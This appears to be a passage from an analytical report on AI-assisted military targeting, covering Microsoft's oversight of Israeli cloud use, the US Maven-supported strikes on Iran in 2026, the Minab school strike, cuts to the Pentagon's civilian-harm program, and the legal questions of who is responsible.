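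Microsoft has since added a channel for employees to raise concerns anonymously about how customers use its technology. It is also revising its checks before national security contracts and its oversight of staff who hold foreign security clearances. The change in oversight could help if a clearance requires an engineer in Israel to withhold information from a reviewer in Seattle. The company could also monitor its billing data for warning signs without opening customers' files. If a customer's storage grew tenfold in a year, for example, Microsoft would have reason to ask questions.

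Terms of service are harder to enforce. Davies and Abraham (2025) report in *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* that Microsoft told Israeli officials Unit 8200 had violated its terms. But Israel's defense ministry kept many of its other contracts with Microsoft, and the digital rights group Access Now complained that Microsoft had not disclosed which services it had suspended and which remained active. According to Microsoft's summary, the ministry apparently planned to move the surveillance data to a competing cloud platform.

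Microsoft's terms also require customers to keep AI under human oversight, but Microsoft can't check this without seeing how they make decisions. A contract could instead name an independent inspector with an Israeli security clearance, who would examine a random sample of decisions and tell the supplier only whether the customer had met the terms. A military would probably resist, and it could switch to a supplier that asked for less. Governments could make switching harder by requiring all suppliers to include the same inspection in their contracts.

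## The Iran war and the Minab school strike

When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, US forces struck targets about as fast as Israel had in the first weeks in Gaza. Pulse's *Pentagon Details Scope of Operation Epic Fury* cites a Pentagon press conference for the figure of more than 1,000 targets hit in the first 24 hours. Maven was central to the targeting. About an hour into the bombing, missiles destroyed an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed some 120 children. The Pentagon has investigated the strike but not released its findings, so most of what the public knows about the cause comes from unnamed officials.

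### Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days

US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, reported more than 11,000 targets by March 28 in its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), and more than 13,000 in its sheet for April 6. Gen. Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the same total for the 38 days of combat before the April ceasefire, including 4,000 "dynamic" targets, which appear once aircraft are already in the air (Lopez, 2026, *Epic Fury quelled for now, objectives accomplished, U.S. forces remain ready*). The average was about 340 targets a day, or one every four minutes. On the first day it was one every 86 seconds.

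In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told Congress that Maven and the War Data Platform had enabled these strikes and cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also said that synchronizing targeting in the region now took hours instead of weeks. DefenseScoop reported that Adm. Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, made a similar claim about AI tools without naming any system. None of these figures measures how long a person spent checking a target.

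The pace alone doesn't show that the checks were shallow. About 9,000 of the targets were not dynamic, so planners could have chosen them days or years ahead. If two people had each spent half an hour on every one of the first 1,000 targets, the work would have taken 1,000 person-hours, which 125 people could do in one eight-hour day. The dynamic targets are more worrying, because someone had to approve about 105 of them a day while aircraft were already in the air.

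Outsiders would need three other numbers to judge the reviews: how many proposed targets the reviewers rejected, how old the newest image of each site was, and how long each reviewer looked at it. The Pentagon does not appear to have published any of them. Even the number of decisions is uncertain, because one target can include several buildings. Satellite images of the Minab site show at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 meters, according to *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, a Reuters investigation in The Business Standard.

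The target count is also a poor measure of success. By July, Cooper had told Washington that Central Command had mostly run out of listed targets, according to an Axios report cited in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). But the fighting was still going on in November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

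### What happened at the school

The strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school at about 10:45 a.m. local time, a provincial governor told an Iranian news agency (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to at least 175. O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children.

The school building had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's military. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Amnesty International analyzed satellite images and found that a wall separating the building from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. The school had its own website. The neighboring compound included a pharmacy, a gym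 and a sports field, and a map showed living quarters for a Guard missile unit about 165 yards from the school, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Even with a correct entry for the school, planners would therefore still have had a real but awkward target next door.

The evidence that the United States fired the missiles is strong. Reuters found that at least one Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, hit the cluster of buildings. President Trump suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks, but no US official has offered evidence that it does. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* reports that Cooper told a House committee in May that the Minab strike matched a US strike and US munitions. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school site. The US government has still not publicly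 accepted responsibility, and in July Trump said he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

### The officials' account and the companies' replies

The fullest account of the cause is a Bloomberg investigation, which appeared in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Officials who had worked on the Pentagon's internal investigation described a series of small failures:

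- The site was still on file as a Guard facility, although images had shown the changes for almost a decade.
- An analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database.
- The White House wanted an overwhelming first attack, which shortened the time for finalizing targets.
- Staff fed the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day.
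- Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It was unclear why they expected this.

Later articles in other newspapers repeat these findings, often without new evidence. The finding about outdated intelligence has better support, because TIME (2026) and other outlets had reported in March that officers used old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service.

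*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the people who study images and build target lists, rather than AI. They thought AI was unlikely to have made this error, since an internet search could have found the school. Much of their account describes how the military normally reviews targets, so it is weaker evidence about what happened in this case.

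The two accounts differ less than the headlines suggest. In neither did a model misidentify a school as a barracks. The officials Bloomberg cites describe an error of omission. Old data and too much trust in Maven could both have contributed, and better software might have prevented the strike on the school.

Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This and the officials' account could both be true, because Maven could have worked as designed while its users expected something else. Two people familiar with the company's contracts told Bloomberg that such misunderstandings are not uncommon. The published descriptions of Maven courses do not mention which checks the software leaves to people. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that rechecks the intelligence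 behind a target, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. If so, the Minab entry was probably not the only one with a problem.

Anthropic's role is even less clear. Military Times reported that its Claude model ranked targets in Maven and drafted legal justifications for strikes. If Claude drafted one for Minab, the draft would have relied on the same wrong classification and could have made the file look more carefully reviewed than it was. Central Command declined to comment on whether AI had a role. The Next Web reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. It is believable that he did not know, given how little Microsoft could see of the Israeli military's work.

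### Five possible failures and their records

Investigators could test the competing explanations against records that probably exist. The table lists the most useful ones and their likely holders.

| Possible failure | Record that would confirm it | Likely holder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stale database entry | Edit history of the site's entry, with the date of the last review and the images used | DIA |
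| Missed no-strike listing | The no-strike list in force on February 28, and the result of comparing the target with it | Central Command's targeting staff |
| Wrong AI output | What Maven displayed for the site, how it ranked the site, and the model version | CDAO and Central Command |
| Hurried approval | Names and times for each review, and the images each reviewer opened | Central Command |
| Warning not passed on | The 2019 note, and a log of who read or forwarded it | The agency that ran the unconnected system |

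A **stale entry** is the best-supported failure. The edit history would show whether nobody had reviewed the site since the wall went up, which would be a problem of staffing or priorities, or whether someone had reviewed it and missed the wall, which would be a problem of skill. To estimate how many other entries were out of date, Central Command could pick 300 of the roughly 9,000 planned targets at random and compare each with recent images. If none of the 300 had changed use, the rate among all planned targets would probably be below 1 percent, which could still mean up to 90 wrong sites.

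Armed forces keep a no-strike list of places, such as schools and hospitals, that they must not attack unless those places lose their legal protection. Public accounts do not establish whether the Minab school was on the list. It probably was not if analysts had never identified the building as a school. If it was listed, someone either failed to check the target against the list or checked only a single point in the compound and missed the school at its edge.

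Of the possible explanations, wrong AI output has the weakest evidence. Military Times reported that Maven correctly identifies objects about 60 percent of the time. That figure would matter if the software had identified the school from an image, but the officials say the classification was already in the data. Maven's ranking may have been reasonable for a real Guard facility. A saved copy of the screen would be most useful for showing whether users could see how old the intelligence was. If the label "Guard facility" appeared without a date, the design made the error harder to notice.

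**Hurried approval.** People involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that staff once needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, and that before the war Maven had cut much of that work to several minutes. Approving a target is a separate step. Albergotti reported that reviewers would normally have looked at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and could have asked for a computer comparison of old and new images. It is unclear whether anyone did. The school could not move, so the haste came from the plan to hit everything at once. A full decision record, like the constructed example for the pipe truck, would show whether anyone opened a recent image.

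The published details fit a warning that never reached the people choosing targets, although O'Connor mentions "ignored warnings". An access log could show which happened. If a targeting officer read the 2019 note and did nothing, that officer bears some responsibility. If nobody outside the analyst's office could see the note, the fault lies mainly with whoever left the two systems unconnected for seven years.

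None of these records would fully explain the reported over-reliance on Maven. Investigators would also have to ask the staff what they thought the software did and who had told them that. Investigators have at least interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

### The unreleased investigation

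The internal investigation began in March 2026, and by September it had been nearly complete for months, officials told Bloomberg. In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that they intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said only that the investigation was continuing. It had released no findings by November 26 and does not appear to have released any since.

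Congress has asked since March whether Maven identified the school as a target and whether a person verified it. The House defense bill would require the Pentagon to give the final investigation report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon could delay that deadline by calling the investigation unfinished, so a fixed date would work better. The bill also wouldn't require the Pentagon to release the report to the public.

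According to a public notice, the DoD Office of Inspector General is examining whether commands followed the military's six-step targeting process, but only in Southern Command's area, which covers Central and South America. There appears to be no equivalent public evaluation for Iran.

### Cuts to the civilian-harm program

Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike, officials told Bloomberg. These teams map the homes, schools and hospitals around a target, estimate who will be there and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine. The officials attributed the lack of a review partly to staff cuts and partly to a decision to leave the teams out of planning.

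The Pentagon had expanded this work after a drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians in August 2021. A 2022 action plan set 11 objectives and 133 actions, due by the end of September 2025. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found that the department had not fully met any of the objectives (report DOWIG-2026-084, May 13, 2026).

The program had problems before the cuts. Many offices had trouble hiring qualified people. The steering committee did not assign lead offices for the actions until December 2024, more than two years into the plan. Officials said the data in the progress tracker was inaccurate, and a platform for recording civilian harm had failed user tests. Even so, the department had mostly completed six or seven of the 11 objectives by February 2025 (the evaluation contains both counts).

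That month, the acting policy chief and the Army secretary separately proposed to eliminate or sharply reduce the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the program's hub. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but much of the department acted as if he had approved the cuts. The steering committee stopped meeting. The Army stopped paying for the platform for recording civilian harm and for instructors who trained "red teams", groups that challenge the assumptions behind a plan. One command had given up most of its civilian-harm staff by March 2025.

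Just Security reported that the department had hired more than 160 people for this work by the end of 2024 and that about 10 percent remained by mid-2026. The article was written by an employee of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, but Bloomberg's sources gave a similar figure of fewer than 20. Both outlets reported that Central Command's team had shrunk from about 10 people to one.

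Two of the inspector general's findings are especially relevant to Minab. The commands' intelligence products still lacked information about the civilian surroundings of targets. The Joint Staff had also not set standard levels of certainty for identifying a target, so two officers could both call a site "confirmed" on very different evidence. *The DoD Should Standardize Terminology for Targeting*, a separate advisory from the DoD Office of Inspector General, made a similar recommendation on February 12, 2026, 16 days before the strike. Its full text is classified.

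The evaluators finished their work in September 2025, before the war, so they could not establish whether the cuts contributed to the deaths at Minab. The officials Bloomberg cited were not sure that a review would have raised doubts about the site. At two hours per target, even the old team of 10 would have needed five 40-hour weeks to review the first 1,000 targets. The team could have done that for targets planned well ahead, or started with sites close to homes and shops. One person could have done very little. An automatic comparison of every target with public maps would have cost less than a review by either, and might have found the school from its own website.

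Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. He thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine made the decision. The cuts have weakened those checks too. In May, a senator asked Cooper about reports of nearly 40 strikes on hospitals and schools in Iran, and Cooper said Central Command had not looked into them. Five days later he said his team had spent the weekend on the reports and that only Minab matched a US strike. A team can compare 40 places with a list of strikes in a weekend, but that is too little time to interview witnesses or examine weapon fragments, and the comparison could miss cases where the list or the reported location was wrong.

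The inspector general made two recommendations, and both were unresolved at publication. One called for a plan to ensure that the department complies with two laws on civilian harm. Elbridge Colby, the policy chief, argued that the plan was unnecessary because the department had named a responsible official, as one law requires, and still had full-time staff at the center that the other law protects. The evaluators answered that the official must also oversee compliance and that the center has specific tasks. Their reading is better, because under Colby's a single employee with no budget would satisfy both laws.

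The evaluation concluded that the department "may not comply" with its policy on civilian harm. Just Security overstated this finding by describing the evaluation as revealing violations. The Intercept (2026) reported that the center's former head of harm assessments called the evaluation a "whitewash" for playing down the damage. The Intercept also reported that Sen. Elizabeth Warren and nine other lawmakers told Hegseth in July that the cuts had left the Pentagon unable to follow the law.

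### Who answers in law

Analysts, lawyers, commanders and a launch crew may all have handled the Minab target. Lawyers have to assess each person's conduct separately, and then the state's.

The approving commander had a full duty to verify the target, even though Maven had recommended it. But courts generally judge commanders on the information they had or could reasonably have obtained. The commander would have a strong defense if the file contained a recent image and a fresh assessment, even if both were wrong, but a weak one if it contained an undated classification that was ten years old. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions presumes that a school is not in military use when there is doubt, but this protects the school only if someone doubts that it is a military target.

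UN investigators reported in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that the failure "went beyond negligence". They found reasonable grounds to believe it had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The reference to negligence matters because a failure to verify is not automatically a crime. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness, but not negligence, as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians.

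The United States has taken a narrower view. In 2015 a US gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Central Command found that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict, but it did not call this a war crime because they had not known they were attacking a hospital. It disciplined 16 people, and none faced a criminal trial. A defense lawyer could make the same argument about Minab. The lawyer could also argue that the strike was not indiscriminate, because that term usually means an attack without a specific military target, and the Minab strike had a specific target, though the wrong one. On the public evidence, the UN finding about verification is more convincing than the finding of a war crime, which depends on what particular people knew.

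People who made smaller mistakes could still be punished. US military law makes neglect of duty an offense, even without intent to cause harm. An analyst who marked the site as checked without looking at it might be guilty of this. It would be much harder to blame someone who had 500 entries to review and never reached this one.

Superiors are responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. This rule may not cover the people who set the timetable or cut the civilian-harm staff, because if every subordinate made an honest mistake, there may be no crime. Superiors who helped plan the attack have their own duty to take precautions, but a budget decision made a year earlier is probably too remote from the attack for that duty to apply.

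State responsibility fits the Minab case best, because a state is responsible for what its armed forces do and nobody has to prove which officer was at fault. Knowledge scattered among agencies also counts for more against a state than against an individual. The commander may never have heard of the 2019 note, but the US government had it for seven years. State responsibility is difficult to enforce, however, because the UN report is not binding and neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court, which in any case tries individuals.

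The hardest legal question may be what was feasible. The United States could argue that it had one civilian-harm specialist for the region and could not review every site in time. Under the law, what is feasible depends largely on the resources a force has, so a poor country is not required to buy satellites. But the United States already had the images, the note and, until 2025, the staff. The legal duty would mean very little if a government could reduce it by dismissing the people who carry it out.

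Training and contracts would also be evidence of who was responsible. If an instructor or company representative told staff that Maven checked for outdated intelligence, it was more reasonable for them to rely on it, and whoever told them bears more of the responsibility. Staff have a weaker excuse if a course warned them that Maven did not check. Central Command could find out what staff were taught by collecting the course slides and attendance lists.
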